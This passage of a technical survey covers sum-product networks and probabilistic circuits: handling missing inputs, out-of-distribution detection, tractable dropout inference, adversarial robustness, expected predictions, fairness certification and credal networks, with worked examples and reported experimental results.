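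On the small tables, the circuit did clearly worse than TabSyn and both pretrained Transformers. It did best there at its smallest size, 64 units. At 256 units its generation score fell to 0.63, which suggests overfitting. The pretrained models have an advantage when data are scarce because they have already been trained on millions of synthetic tables, while the circuit learns only from the table's own rows, at most 2,000 of them. Scassola and colleagues had not tested the pretrained models or any table this small.

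As a classifier, the circuit predicted 84.7% of labels correctly on the larger tables, compared with 85.4% for XGBoost, and its probabilities were nearly as well calibrated. On the small tables it predicted 78.4% correctly, compared with 84.0% for XGBoost and 87.4% for TabICL. Using XGBoost for the labels and the circuit for generation beat using the circuit alone at every compute budget where the circuit was the best single model, because XGBoost needs so little computation.

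## Tests with missing, unfamiliar and corrupted inputs

Researchers have tested SPNs on inputs with missing values, unfamiliar kinds of input, and inputs changed by noise or an attacker. Most of these tests used small images or tables of binary data.

### Classifying with missing inputs

A classifier built on a joint model can sum out whatever is missing. A RAT-SPN, the randomly structured network from 2018, has one root per class, and the root for class y gives the density S_y of an image under that class. If only some pixels x_o are available, setting the leaves of the others to 1 turns each root into a marginal. Bayes' rule then gives

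p(y | x_o) = p(y) · S_y(x_o) / Σ_k p(k) · S_k(x_o).

An ordinary neural classifier has no joint model to sum over, so its user has to fill in a value for each missing pixel.

In their 2018 experiments, Peharz and colleagues trained their best RAT-SPN for MNIST handwritten digits for 20 more passes through the data, using various values of λ, the weight on classification as opposed to modelling the images. They then randomly deleted between 0 and 99% of the pixels in each test image. The neural network treated missing pixels the way it treats dropped inputs in dropout training.

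With λ = 0.2, the RAT-SPN classified 97.58% of complete images correctly, about 0.6 percentage points below the best RAT-SPN. Its accuracy fell slowly as more pixels went missing, and with more than 60% missing it was far more accurate than the neural network. With λ = 1, the RAT-SPN summed out missing pixels in the same way as the λ = 0.2 model but was about as sensitive to them as the neural network, so exact summation helps only if the model has learned a good distribution.

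The neural baseline was also weak. It did not estimate missing pixels from their neighbours, and none of its inputs marked which pixels were missing. Random deletion is a mild test for images because a missing pixel usually has a surviving neighbour with a similar value. A sticker covering half of a digit would remove more information.

### When a gap carries information

Summing out a missing value is justified only under a condition on why it is missing. Let x_u be the missing values and m the pattern of gaps. The correct posterior is

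p(y | x_o, m) ∝ Σ_{x_u} p(y, x_o, x_u) · p(m | y, x_o, x_u).

If the last factor depends only on the observed values x_o, it comes out of the sum and cancels, leaving the formula the network uses. Statisticians then call the values "missing at random". The clinic meets this condition if nurses test patients with a fever more often than others, because the record shows who has a fever. The MNIST experiment met it by design.

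Suppose instead that nurses notice how ill a patient looks, which the record does not show, and therefore test 95% of infected patients but only 30% of the others. For an untested patient with a fever, the clinic's network gives a 47% chance of infection. But few infected patients go untested, so the correct probability is

0.080 × 0.05 / (0.080 × 0.05 + 0.090 × 0.70) = 0.004/0.067,

or about 6%. In the earlier treatment example, treating was worthwhile above 1 in 11, so the error changes the decision.

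The remedy is to add "test was run" to the model as another yes-or-no variable, with probability 0.95 in the infected branch and 0.30 in the other. The network then gives the correct 6%. This works only while the nurses keep the same testing habits. If the clinic starts testing everyone and a patient's result gets lost, the learned link between a missing result and infection becomes misleading.

### Likelihood as a warning sign

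A joint model also gives a density for the input itself, which might reveal that an image is unlike the training data. Peharz and colleagues tested this with their MNIST network at λ = 0.2. They gave it MNIST test images, photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and handwritten digits from another collection (SEMEION), after converting the last two to the size and greyscale of MNIST. The log-likelihoods clearly separated MNIST from both other sets. As a control, they combined the outputs of a neural classifier in the same way, and the scores for the different sets overlapped heavily.

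The researchers also inspected individual MNIST images, using log-likelihood cut-offs that each marked off roughly 5% of the test set. Images below −2,000 looked odd, and the researchers could not read two of the ten misclassified digits they displayed from this group. Misclassified images above −850 were mostly ambiguous, such as a 2 that resembles a 7, so a low likelihood flagged strange images but not ambiguous ones.

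These scores behave much like distances. The leaves were bell curves with a standard deviation fixed at 1, because learning the deviations gave worse results. For a product of 784 such curves, the log-density is −720.4 minus half the squared distance from the means. A score of −850 corresponds to an average squared difference of about 0.33 per pixel from a well-matching component, and −2,000 to about 3.3. A low score is of limited use as a warning because it can reflect a different scanning or writing style, even for digits the classifier was trained on. SEMEION's images, for example, show the same ten digits as MNIST.

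### Confident labels for unfamiliar images

Five years later, Ventola, Braun and colleagues (2023) reported in *Probabilistic Circuits That Know What They Don't Know* that circuits fail to recognise unfamiliar data. Their experiment also used RAT-SPNs but differed from the earlier one in almost every other way.

| | 2018 experiment | 2023 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | MNIST | SVHN |
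| Training objective | mixed, λ = 0.2 | classification only, λ = 1 |
| Unfamiliar images | SVHN, SEMEION | CIFAR-100, CINIC, LSUN |
| Warning sign | low likelihood of the image | high entropy of the class probabilities |

CIFAR-100 and CINIC contain photographs of objects, and LSUN contains scenes. At an entropy threshold that accepted 95% of the house-number images, the circuit flagged only 24% of the LSUN images as unfamiliar.

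Much of the disagreement comes from whether the warning sign is a low likelihood or a low class probability. Class probabilities depend only on the ratios between the values at the roots, so an image can be extremely improbable under every class and still get a confident label. Suppose two equally common classes have a single input, normally distributed with means of 1 and −1 and standard deviations of 1. At x = 10, the density of the input is about 5 × 10^−19, so a test based on likelihood would flag it. But the first class is e^20 times as probable as the second, so the classifier is more than 99.9999% confident, and its confidence grows as x increases.

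The 2023 circuits could not simply have switched to likelihood, because training with λ = 1 gives no reason to trust it. The two experiments are compatible, since a network trained partly to model its inputs can have a useful likelihood even though label confidence is a poor guide to unfamiliarity in a network trained only to classify.

### Noise in the data and uncertainty about the model

*Probabilistic Circuits for Uncertainty Quantification*, a review by Herold and von Gaisberg-Helfenberg for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, discusses a further distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as rain on a car's sensor, and collecting more data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance about the right model, for example when the car meets a kind of object absent from its training data.

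A single fitted SPN does not distinguish uncertainty about an outcome from uncertainty about its own weights. For example, the fitted weight for infection is 0.1 whether 1 of 10 patients is infected or 100 of 1,000. The standard error is about 0.095 with ten patients and 0.0095 with a thousand, but neither network stores it. Bayesian SPNs can represent uncertainty about the weights by sampling many networks, and other methods replace each weight with a range.

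The review overstates what a single network can do when it presents exact marginals as a rigorous answer to the epistemic problem. Summing out missing values makes a distribution flatter only on average, so the result doesn't always reflect the lost information, contrary to what the review suggests. In the clinic, removing a patient's fever reading can change the probability of infection from 47% to 10%, which is a more certain answer even though there is less evidence.

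The review is more cautious about calibration. Training maximizes the joint likelihood, so a conditional distribution computed afterwards is not guaranteed to be accurate. For a 784-pixel image with one label, the training score has 784 terms for the pixels and only one for the label.

For continuous variables, the paper proposes checking calibration by computing the percentile at which each true value falls in its predicted distribution. If the predictions are calibrated, 10% of the values fall below the tenth percentile, 20% below the twentieth, and so on. An SPN can compute these percentiles exactly. The paper also outlines a repair that stretches the variable's scale until the percentiles are evenly spread. It states that the result can still be a tractable circuit, but leaves the details for a later publication.

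### Dropout without sampling

Monte Carlo dropout, a common way to estimate model uncertainty in neural networks, runs the network many times with random connections removed and measures how much the output varies. Ventola and colleagues developed tractable dropout inference (TDI), which estimates the model uncertainty of an existing circuit by computing the mean and variance of its output under dropout in one upward pass.

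Suppose each edge below a sum node survives with probability q and disappears with probability p = 1 − q. The node's output becomes

S = Σ_i δ_i · w_i · N_i,

where δ_i is 1 if edge i survives and 0 otherwise. Since δ_i has mean q and is independent of the child N_i,

E[S] = q · Σ_i w_i · E[N_i].

For the variance, δ_i² equals δ_i, so a single term has

Var[δ_i · N_i] = q · E[N_i²] − q² · E[N_i]² = q · (Var[N_i] + p · E[N_i]²).

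Adding the terms gives

Var[S] = q · Σ_i w_i² · (Var[N_i] + p · E[N_i]²) + q² · Σ_{i≠j} w_i · w_j · Cov[N_i, N_j].

The children of a product node share no variables and are therefore independent, so their means multiply and

Var[P] = Π_i (Var[N_i] + E[N_i]²) − Π_i E[N_i]².

Leaves have zero variance, and in a tree the covariances are also zero. Where nodes share children, the covariances have a closed form for RAT-SPNs. For other graphs, a user can bound or ignore them.

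In the clinic's network with a positive test, the root's children output 0.9 and 0.05 and have weights 0.1 and 0.9. With p = 0.1, the mean is 0.9 × 0.135 = 0.1215 and the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 × (0.09² + 0.045²) = 0.00091, so the standard deviation is 0.030. Listing the four combinations of surviving edges gives the same values.

In the last step, TDI computes each class probability by dividing one root's output by a sum of outputs. The mean and variance of such a ratio have no simple formula, so Ventola and colleagues approximated them with a second-order Taylor expansion. This avoids sampling noise, but the class probabilities TDI uses for its warnings are not exact.

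The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images that each method flagged, averaged over all entropy thresholds. All the models were trained on house numbers.

| Model | CIFAR-100 | CINIC | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAT-SPN | 29.3 | 29.9 | 30.3 |
| RAT-SPN with TDI | 64.6 | 66.1 | 81.8 |
| RAT-SPN, 100 random passes | 68.5 | 70.0 | 84.9 |
| Plain neural network | 56.0 | 58.1 | 55.9 |
| Plain neural network, 100 random passes | 80.8 | 95.9 | 80.5 |
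| LeNet (image network) | 17.1 | 15.6 | 2.6 |
| LeNet, 100 random passes | 43.4 | 92.9 | 29.5 |

TDI more than doubled the circuit's scores and nearly matched the results of 100 random passes with a fraction of the computation. But exact inference gave the circuit no advantage over the neural network here. Without dropout, the network flagged more unfamiliar images than the circuit did, and with dropout it beat TDI on two of the three datasets.

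A model that assigned high uncertainty to every image would also score well in this table, so error rates on both kinds of image are more informative. At its best threshold, the ordinary circuit wrongly rejected 28.7% of the house numbers and wrongly accepted 21.8% of the LSUN scenes. With TDI, a threshold of 0.6 reduced these errors to 13.2% and 10.2%.

It is less clear what the dropout variance measures. For a single sum node whose children have no variance of their own, dividing the variance by the squared mean gives

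Var[S] / E[S]² = (p/q) · Σ_i r_i²,

where r_i is child i's share of the node's ordinary output. The ratio is highest when one child accounts for the whole output, and it does not change if every child becomes a million times less probable. It also doesn't depend on how much data produced the weights. Weights of 0.1 and 0.9 give the same ratio whether they come from ten patients or ten thousand, and the user chooses p. The experiments show that TDI can be a useful warning sign, but it does not measure epistemic uncertainty in the sense of ignorance that shrinks with more data.

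### High density does not mean familiar

Likelihood can also fail when a network models its training data perfectly. Consider a product node over 100 independent leaves, each a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The log-density is

ln p(x) = −50 · ln(2π) − ½ · Σ_i x_i².

The log-density is −91.9 at the origin, where all values are 0. In a typical sample the squares add up to about 100, so the log-density is about −141.9, with a standard deviation of about 7. The log-density at the origin is therefore 50 nats (units of the natural logarithm) higher than in a typical sample, which makes the density about 5 × 10^21 times as high.

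Yet samples almost never fall near the origin, because the region there has so little volume. The chance that the squares add up to 25 or less is below one in ten trillion. If the variables are sensor readings, the origin might mean that all 100 sensors have frozen at their average values. An alarm for low likelihood would not go off, because this input has the highest likelihood of all.

Related failures occur with real images. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) found that likelihoods from deep generative models cannot by themselves identify inputs like the training data. For example, models trained on the object photographs in CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. RAT-SPNs trained on CIFAR-10 did not show this reversal, although their scores for the two sets overlapped. The definition of an SPN does not rule out the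 reversal, since the Gaussian example is itself an SPN.

A typicality test flags scores that are too high as well as too low, so it would catch the frozen sensors. But it misses an input with one reading of 10 and 99 readings of 0. The squares add up to 100, the expected total, so the log-density is typical even though a reading ten standard deviations from the mean should almost never occur. Checking the log-density at that sensor's leaf would catch the problem.

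*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) partly defends using density to detect unfamiliar inputs. If those inputs are spread evenly over the space, ranking by density is the best possible test. This is because the best test compares an input's density under the familiar distribution with its density under the unfamiliar one, and an even spread makes the unfamiliar density constant. Frozen sensors violate the assumption of an even spread because they produce one particular point.

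The result also depends on how the inputs are represented. If each of the 100 readings is replaced by its percentile, the density becomes 1 everywhere, so it can no longer be used to rank inputs. In the 2025 experiments, densities computed in a diffusion model's compressed representation performed as well as the best detection methods.

### Looking inside the network

Every node in an SPN has its own distribution, so a test can use more than the root's. In *Membership Circuits*, Wittelsbach, Skryagin and colleagues test whether an input belongs to the modelled distribution by computing exact p-values for inputs with many variables. They combine p-values from individual nodes on the way up to the root.

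Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, test batches of inputs instead. They record the outputs of all the leaves and sum nodes for each row, average them over the batch, and measure how far these averages are from the values that the network expects. For a node n with scope S, the expected value is

μ_n = Σ p(x_S) · p_n(x_S),

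where p is the root's marginal over S and the sum runs over all values of those variables. This is a product of two compatible circuits, so a structured-decomposable network can compute it exactly. The variances, which set the alarm threshold, come from similar products. The method needs no stored training data, but so far it covers only discrete variables.

To test it on five tabular datasets, they trained a network on the rows of one class and treated the other classes as unfamiliar. They set each threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar batches detected, with the percentage of false alarms on real familiar data in brackets.

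| Rows in batch | Node averages | Root likelihood | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 (3.7) | 9.0 (4.7) | 11.9 (5.0) |
| 10 | 71.6 (6.5) | 27.6 (5.4) | 35.2 (4.8) |
| 100 | 98.7 (8.6) | 54.2 (7.0) | 60.8 (9.1) |
| 1,000 | 100 (17.8) | 77.4 (44.6) | 85.1 (75.3) |

None of the methods did much better than chance on a single row. TDI, which Bhumika K and colleagues adapted to this setting, performed almost the same as the root likelihood. Single images were easier on digits reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, where typicality detected 62% of the unfamiliar ones. The node averages did much better than the other two scores on batches of ten or more. This makes the node averages suitable for monitoring a stream of data for gradual changes, but they can't stop a system from acting on one strange input.

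The false alarms come from errors in the learned model, even though every quantity in the test was exact for that model. As the batch grows, random variation in its averages shrinks, but any mismatch between the network and the real data stays the same, so a large enough batch sets off the alarm. With full-size digits (28 by 28 pixels), batches of 1,000 familiar images did so 82% of the time.

### Noise and adversarial changes

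Ventola and colleagues also rotated MNIST digits in steps from 0 to 90 degrees. The entropy of the class probabilities rose earlier and further with TDI than without it, and TDI did not change the accuracy. They also applied 15 kinds of corruption to the house numbers, including frost, blur and random noise, each at five strengths. With TDI, entropy generally rose as the corruption worsened, and TDI also improved accuracy under some kinds of corruption. For zoom blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, entropy rose little, but accuracy hardly fell either.

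Robust training is meant to limit the damage in advance. In 2022, Peddi, Rahman and Gogate proposed RL-TPM, which trains a circuit against an adversary that may change up to ε yes-or-no values in each training row to lower the row's likelihood. The circuit then learns to give the changed rows a higher likelihood. The method requires the training data and a new model.

Ciotinga, Dai and Choi (2026), in *PeTeR*, start from a finished circuit P̂ and use no data. They look for a circuit P that solves

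max_P min_Q E_Q[log P(X)], subject to CW(P̂, Q) ≤ ε.

Here Q is an adversarial distribution near the original. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. Computing it is #P-hard even for independent variables, so PeTeR uses the Circuit-Wasserstein distance CW, which only allows moves that follow the circuit's structure. For two leaves, CW is the ordinary Wasserstein distance. For two product nodes, it is the sum of the distances between matching children. For two sum nodes, it comes from a small linear program that moves weight between the children while minimizing the total distance.

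The algorithm begins with P and Q as copies of P̂ and repeats two steps:

1. Draw samples from Q and adjust P to make them more probable.
2. Adjust Q several times to make its samples less probable under P, with a penalty if CW exceeds ε.

Without determinism, computing the expected logarithm in the objective is #P-hard. The second step therefore lowers an upper bound on it, log E_Q[P(X)], which requires only a product of compatible circuits to compute.

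Ciotinga and colleagues tested the method on seven of the standard binary datasets. For the attacked test sets, they changed 1, 3 or 5 values in each row, choosing the changes greedily to do the most damage to the ordinary circuit. The table shows average log-likelihoods for three of the datasets.

| Dataset, values changed | Clean: ordinary | Clean: RL-TPM | Clean: PeTeR | Attacked: ordinary | Attacked: RL-TPM | Attacked: PeTeR |
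|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLTCS, 1 | −6.09 | −9.36 | −6.79 | −11.26 | −10.91 | −9.31 |
| NLTCS, 5 | −6.09 | −10.86 | −9.90 | −23.02 | −10.61 | −11.75 |
| Plants, 1 | −14.46 | −21.01 | −14.98 | −23.39 | −22.59 | −19.62 |
| Plants, 5 | −14.46 | −23.64 | −17.23 | −52.40 | −27.54 | −33.30 |
| DNA, 1 | −79.97 | −82.69 | −81.05 | −87.68 | −86.67 | −85.12 |
| DNA, 5 | −79.97 | −85.85 | −84.23 | −117.82 | −98.24 | −96.08 |

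PeTeR beat the ordinary circuit in all 21 comparisons on attacked data. It beat RL-TPM in only 10 of the 21, although the paper's text reports a majority. PeTeR won six of the seven comparisons with RL-TPM when one value was changed, but only one of seven when five values were changed. A likely reason is that CW overestimates the Wasserstein distance, so a limit of ε on CW covers fewer distributions than the same limit on the Wasserstein distance. PeTeR did better against RL-TPM on clean data and on randomly changed data, winning 19 of 21 comparisons in each case. The ordinary circuit still beat PeTeR in 6 of the 21 comparisons on randomly changed data.

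Some of this robustness comes from spreading probability more evenly, and PeTeR's score on clean NLTCS data fell to −9.90. NLTCS has 16 yes-or-no variables, so a model that gives every combination the same probability scores −16 · ln 2, or −11.09, on any test set. With five changed values, PeTeR scored −11.75, which is worse than that uniform model.

The attack was also aimed at the ordinary circuit. An attacker who knew the PeTeR circuit could tailor the changes to it and would probably do more damage. The experiments measured only likelihood, so they don't show whether a robust circuit leads to better classifications or decisions.

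Robust training also makes low likelihood a weaker sign that a row has been tampered with. On NLTCS with five changed values, the ordinary circuit's average score dropped by 16.9 between clean and attacked rows, while PeTeR's dropped by only 1.9.

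## Guarantees computed on a learned network

One can sometimes express a property of a sum-product network as a query over all inputs, whereas a stress test covers only the inputs that someone tried. An algorithm then computes the query's exact value or a proven bound. For example, one can check whether a loan model favours married applicants by computing the difference between two conditional probabilities.

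Every guarantee computed on a learned network depends on a distribution. Choi, in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Learning for Trustworthy AI*, points out that guarantees about fairness or robustness hold with respect to the distribution of the world in which a system makes its decisions, and that any model of this distribution is uncertain. In most of the work below, the learned model supplies the distribution, so the guarantee is about the model and applies to real people only as far as the model fits them.

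### Expected predictions with missing features

An ordinary classifier has no distribution with which to sum out missing features, but a user can pair it with one. If y stands for the observed features and m for the missing ones, the expected prediction of a classifier F is its average output over the possible missing values:

E(y) = Σ_m P(m | y) · F(y, m)

Khosravi, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *What to Expect of Classifiers?*, proposed this as an alternative to imputation, which fills each gap with a single value such as the mean. The two methods give the same result if F is linear and the features are independent. They differ for logistic regression, which turns a linear score s into a probability σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^−s). Suppose the missing features make the score 0 or 4 with equal chance. Imputing the mean gives σ(2), or 0.88, but the expected prediction is (0.50 + 0.98)/2, or 0.74.

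Computing the expected prediction is NP-hard even for logistic regression with a naive Bayes distribution, in which the features are independent within each class, as in the clinic's network. Khosravi and colleagues therefore find a naive Bayes model that gives the same prediction as the logistic regression on every complete input. The expected prediction is then a conditional probability in that model, which takes linear time to compute.

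Infinitely many naive Bayes models match a given logistic regression, and the method picks the one that best fits the observed features. This choice affects predictions when features are missing. In the paper's two-feature example, two naive Bayes models agree on all four complete inputs, but when X2 is 1 and X1 is missing, one gives the positive class a probability of 0.47 and the other 0.35. Each probability is exact under its own model's feature distribution.

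The experiments removed features completely at random from five datasets. With 60% of the features missing from Splice, a dataset of DNA sequences, the method had a weighted F1 score (a measure of classification quality, at most 100) of 76.6, compared with 66.2 for mean imputation. With 80% missing from Adult, it scored 73.5, lower than the 76.0 for filling every gap with the feature's minimum.

Khosravi, Choi and colleagues (2019), in *On Tractable Computation of Expected Predictions*, extended the idea to richer models. They paired a probabilistic circuit p with a regression circuit g, a deterministic circuit with a number on each edge below a sum node. For a given input, g outputs the total of the numbers on the active edges. If both circuits follow the same vtree, an algorithm can work through matching pairs of nodes. At two sum nodes, it takes a weighted sum over all pairs of children.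 At two product nodes with left and right children, it computes

P(left part active) · E[right part] + P(right part active) · E[left part].

The total time is at most proportional to the size of p times the size of g. Computing higher moments, and therefore the variance of the prediction, takes only a little longer. Without a shared vtree, the problem is #P-hard, consistent with the earlier results on multiplying circuits.

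A classifier also applies the function σ to the output of g, which makes the expectation NP-hard even with a shared vtree. The method approximates it by replacing σ with a Taylor polynomial, whose terms are moments that the algorithm can compute. In the example with scores of 0 and 4, a first-order expansion around the mean gives 0.88 again, and a second-order one gives 0.72, close to the true 0.74. The exact result covers only regression, and the method provides no bound on the approximation error for classification.

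On four regression datasets, the expected prediction generally had a lower error than predictions made after filling in missing features with means, medians or the most probable explanation (MPE). It also beat MICE, which predicts each missing feature from the others. On Elevators, a dataset about controlling an F-16 aircraft, one set of predictions took 31 seconds, compared with 364 for MICE and 994 for sampling from the circuit. Learning the circuit took another 2,105 seconds, but this only has to be done once. The first-order approximation also beat imputation on two image datasets.

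Khosravi and colleagues then used the same algorithm to examine a model of yearly health insurance costs. Its average prediction was $31,355 for smokers and $8,741 for non-smokers. For women it was $14,170, and for men $13,196. This $974 gap also reflects any differences in age or smoking that the circuit associates with sex, so it does not isolate the effect of sex on the prediction.

For female smokers with one child, the computed average was $30,974 in the southeast, where four rows of data matched, and $27,250 in the southwest, where three did. The calculation is exact for the two circuits, but with so few matching rows, the averages mostly reflect how the circuits generalise from other customers.

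### Agreement between a classifier and a cheaper version

Some classifiers rely on medical tests that are expensive or invasive. Trimming a classifier means dropping features to fit a budget and choosing a new decision threshold. Choi and Van den Broeck (2018), in *On Robust Trimming of Bayesian Network Classifiers*, measured how much of the original behaviour survives by the expected classification agreement (ECA):

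ECA = Σ_f P(f) · [original label for f = trimmed label for f]

The bracket is 1 if the labels match and 0 otherwise. The trimmed classifier sees only the features it keeps.

One example is a three-question quiz on a subject that 10% of students are expected to master. A student passes if the probability of mastery given their answers is at least 0.07, which under the model happens 32% of the time. If the instructor keeps only the hardest question and the same threshold, everyone passes, so the shortened quiz agrees with the full one 32% of the time. Raising the threshold to 0.15 passes only students who answer that question correctly, and agreement rises to 75%. Dropping only the easy question and using a threshold of 0.10 gives 91% agreement.

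To find the best trimming, the algorithm branches on whether to keep or drop each feature. It computes an upper bound on the agreement between the trimmed and original classifiers by giving each setting of the kept features the label that the original would give more often. No threshold can give higher agreement, and adding features never lowers the bound. Therefore, if the bound for all the features still available does not exceed the best agreement found so far, the algorithm can skip every subset of them without losing the optimum.

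Choi and Van den Broeck ran their experiments on circuits compiled from naive Bayes models and other Bayesian networks, not on learned SPNs. The search uses probabilities computed from the compiled circuit. When it could select at most a third of the features, the search took 2.2 seconds with 13 features and 408 seconds with 16. An earlier method that tried all subsets took 7.3 and 819 seconds.

The ECA is guaranteed to be exact only under the classifier's own distribution, so Choi and Van den Broeck also measured agreement on test data after selecting half of the features.

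| Dataset | Features chosen for | Agreement with original (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | ECA | 92.5 | 84.9 |
| Heart | accuracy | 90.6 | 79.2 |
| Pima | ECA | 98.6 | 71.2 |
| Pima | accuracy | 94.5 | 72.6 |

The classifier trimmed for agreement with the original was more accurate than the alternative on Heart but slightly less accurate on Pima, where the original was less accurate than on Heart. A trimmed classifier with high agreement keeps the original's mistakes as well as its correct predictions.

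### Searching for discrimination patterns

Fairness tests usually assume that every feature is known. A model that accepts incomplete inputs might treat people fairly when all their features are given but unfairly when some are missing. *Certifying Fairness of Probabilistic Circuits* (Selvam, Van den Broeck and Choi, 2022) gives an algorithm that searches all partial inputs for this unfair treatment.

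Let d be a favourable decision, x the values of one or more sensitive attributes, and y any other known values, possibly none. Together x and y form a discrimination pattern if

|P(d | x, y) − P(d | y)| > δ

for a chosen threshold δ. If a person's chance of a loan falls from 0.60 to 0.45 when they disclose their marital status, the score is 0.15. A model is δ-fair if it has no discrimination patterns at that threshold.

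This test is stricter than some common ones. Selvam and colleagues trained circuits on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will commit further crimes, after altering the data to make them fairer. With the strongest alteration, the favourable-decision rates of different groups differed by only 0.022. The circuit still had 578 patterns with scores above 0.05, and the highest score was 0.123. If the search was complete, the circuit is δ-fair for any δ of at least 0.123, so whether it passes depends on the threshold.

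The algorithm starts with no known values and adds them one at a time. At each step it computes an upper bound on the score of every possible extension. Suppose that, as further values become known, P(d | x, y) can range from 0.40 to 0.55 and P(d | y) from 0.45 to 0.52. The two can then differ by at most 0.52 − 0.40 = 0.12. If δ is 0.15, the algorithm can skip this branch. The true maximum may be smaller, because the two extremes can occur at different values of the remaining features.

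The algorithm needs to consider only complete inputs to find these ranges. The probability of d given a partial input is a weighted average of its probabilities given each completion of that input, so it lies between the smallest and largest of them. By Bayes' rule, P(d | z) for a complete input z increases with the ratio P(z | d)/P(z | not d), so the algorithm has to find the largest and smallest values of this ratio.

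In the clinic's network, with infection in place of the decision, a fever has a ratio of 0.8/0.1 = 8 and a positive test has a ratio of 0.9/0.05 = 18. The largest possible ratio is 8 × 18 = 144, and the prior odds of infection are 1 to 9, so the odds can rise to at most 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. The smallest ratio gives a probability of 0.0026. The model's probability of infection therefore stays between 0.0026 and 0.94 for every combination of findings, complete or partial.

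In a larger circuit, the decision variable must be at the root so that its two branches represent P(z | d) and P(z | not d), and these branches must be deterministic and compatible. At matching product nodes, the algorithm multiplies the children's best ratios. At a pair of sum nodes, it scales the best ratio for each pair of children by the ratio of their weights, then takes the best result. This takes at most quadratic time in the circuit's size, but the number of partial inputs to search can still grow exponentially with the number of features. *Learning Fair Naive Bayes Classifiers by Discovering and Eliminating Discrimination Patterns* (2019) presented an earlier version of the search, with bounds that took linear time but worked only for naive Bayes models.

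Selvam and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. They also tried a faster method that samples partial inputs, favouring those with high scores. The last two columns show how many patterns above 0.05 each method found within the same time limit.

| Dataset | Sensitive + other features | Circuit nodes | Time limit | Exact search | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4 + 3 | 89 | 3 s | 347 | 751 |
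| Income | 2 + 6 | 119 | 5 s | 209 | 1,090 |
| Adult | 4 + 9 | 291 | 600 s | 37,167 | 113,763 |

Sampling found more patterns, but only a completed exact search can prove that none exist. On COMPAS, finding the highest-scoring pattern took 24.4 seconds, compared with 40.2 seconds for checking every partial input. Skipping branches reduced the number of partial inputs examined by a factor of 2.7 on COMPAS, but only 1.2 on Income and 1.3 on Adult. These circuits are tiny by current standards, and the experiments do not show that certification would be practical with dozens of features.

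A long list of patterns is also hard to use. One COMPAS model had 1,164 patterns above 0.1, and 512 of them extended the pattern of disclosing that a person is unmarried when the record shows a low-to-medium supervision level. Selvam and colleagues call this a minimal pattern because every extension of it is discriminatory and no valid shortening of it is. Developers can use minimal patterns to decide where to look first.

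If the circuit makes the decisions, the certificate applies directly to its outputs, whether or not its distribution matches the population. The certificate does not guarantee anything about another decision-maker that the circuit only imitates. The share of people a pattern affects, P(x, y), is always an estimate from the model. The score measures changes in probability rather than in final decisions. With a cut-off of 0.5, a change from 0.49 to 0.51 reverses the decision, while a change from 0.6 to 0.8 does not.

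### Weights that vary within sets

A learned weight is an estimate, and a small change in it might change a conclusion. A credal sum-product network gives each sum node a set of allowed weights instead of one choice. *Credal Sum-Product Networks* (Mauá, Cozman and colleagues, 2017) introduced these models because classifications from learned SPNs can be unreliable and overconfident.

In the three-component network from the first section, P(X1=1) is 0.6 in the first two components and 0.9 in the third. Since the weights add up to 1, P(X1=1) = 0.6 + 0.3·w3. If w3 varies from 0.2 to 0.4, the probability ranges from 0.66 to 0.72, around the original 0.69.

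For a larger network, one upward pass gives the lower bound on a marginal if each sum node uses the allowed weights that minimize its output. A second pass that maximizes the outputs gives the upper bound. Both bounds are exact because no weight or output is negative, so lowering one node's output can never raise the root's.

Conditional probabilities are harder to bound, because the same weights appear in the numerator and the denominator. Suppose w1 and w2 keep their original ratio of 5 to 2 as w3 varies. Then P(X1=1, X2=1) ranges from 0.1663 to 0.1697, and P(X2=1 | X1=1) ranges from 0.236 to 0.252. Dividing the extreme values separately gives too wide a range, 0.231 to 0.257. Its lower end combines the low numerator, which occurs at w3 = 0.2, with the high denominator, which occurs at w3 = 0.4, and no single network has both.

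The exact range comes from testing one candidate bound μ at a time. The conditional probability is at least μ for all allowed weights if the smallest value of

P(X1=1, X2=1) − μ · P(X1=1)

is not negative. In the example, the smallest value is positive for μ = 0.23 and negative for μ = 0.24, so the lower bound lies between them. Repeatedly halving the interval finds it to any desired precision.

Each test takes one pass through a tree-shaped network. The difference can be negative, and a product node with a negative child reaches its minimum when its other children are at their maximum. In a tree, each node has only one parent, so the pass needs either its minimum or its maximum. If several parents share a node, one may need its minimum and another its maximum, and the pass then gives a valid bound that may be too wide. Exact conditional bounds are therefore tractable for the trees that LearnSPN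 produces, but this method does not guarantee them for networks with shared nodes, such as RAT-SPNs.

For a classifier, it is useful to check whether the predicted class stays the same for all allowed weights. In the clinic, a patient with a positive test is more likely infected than not if the root weight for infection is above 0.053. For an untested patient with a fever, the cut-off is 0.111. The sets of allowed weights can reflect how many patients were in the data, which cannot be read from the fitted weight of 0.1 alone. A standard choice, the imprecise Dirichlet model, can give a range of 0.091 to 0.182 for ten patients and 0.0999 to 0.1009 for a thousand. The label for the patient with the positive test is therefore stable in both cases, but the label for the patient with the fever is stable only with a thousand patients.

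Conaty, Martínez del Rincon and de Campos (*Cascading Sum-Product Networks using Robustness*, 2018) used this kind of measure to decide when a classifier should pass a case to another model, and found that this could help improve accuracy on benchmark classification tasks. De Wit, de Campos and colleagues (*Robustness in Sum-Product Networks with Continuous and Categorical Data*, 2019) adapted the measure to mixed data and applied it to fraud in online purchases. Villanueva Llerena and Mauá (*Efficient Algorithms for Robustness Analysis of Maximum A Posteriori Inference*, 2020) extended the analysis to the most probable explanation in deterministic networks.

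These experiments support using robustness to flag doubtful predictions. However, the guarantee only covers every weight in the chosen sets, not errors in the structure or leaves, and a stable label can still be incorrect.

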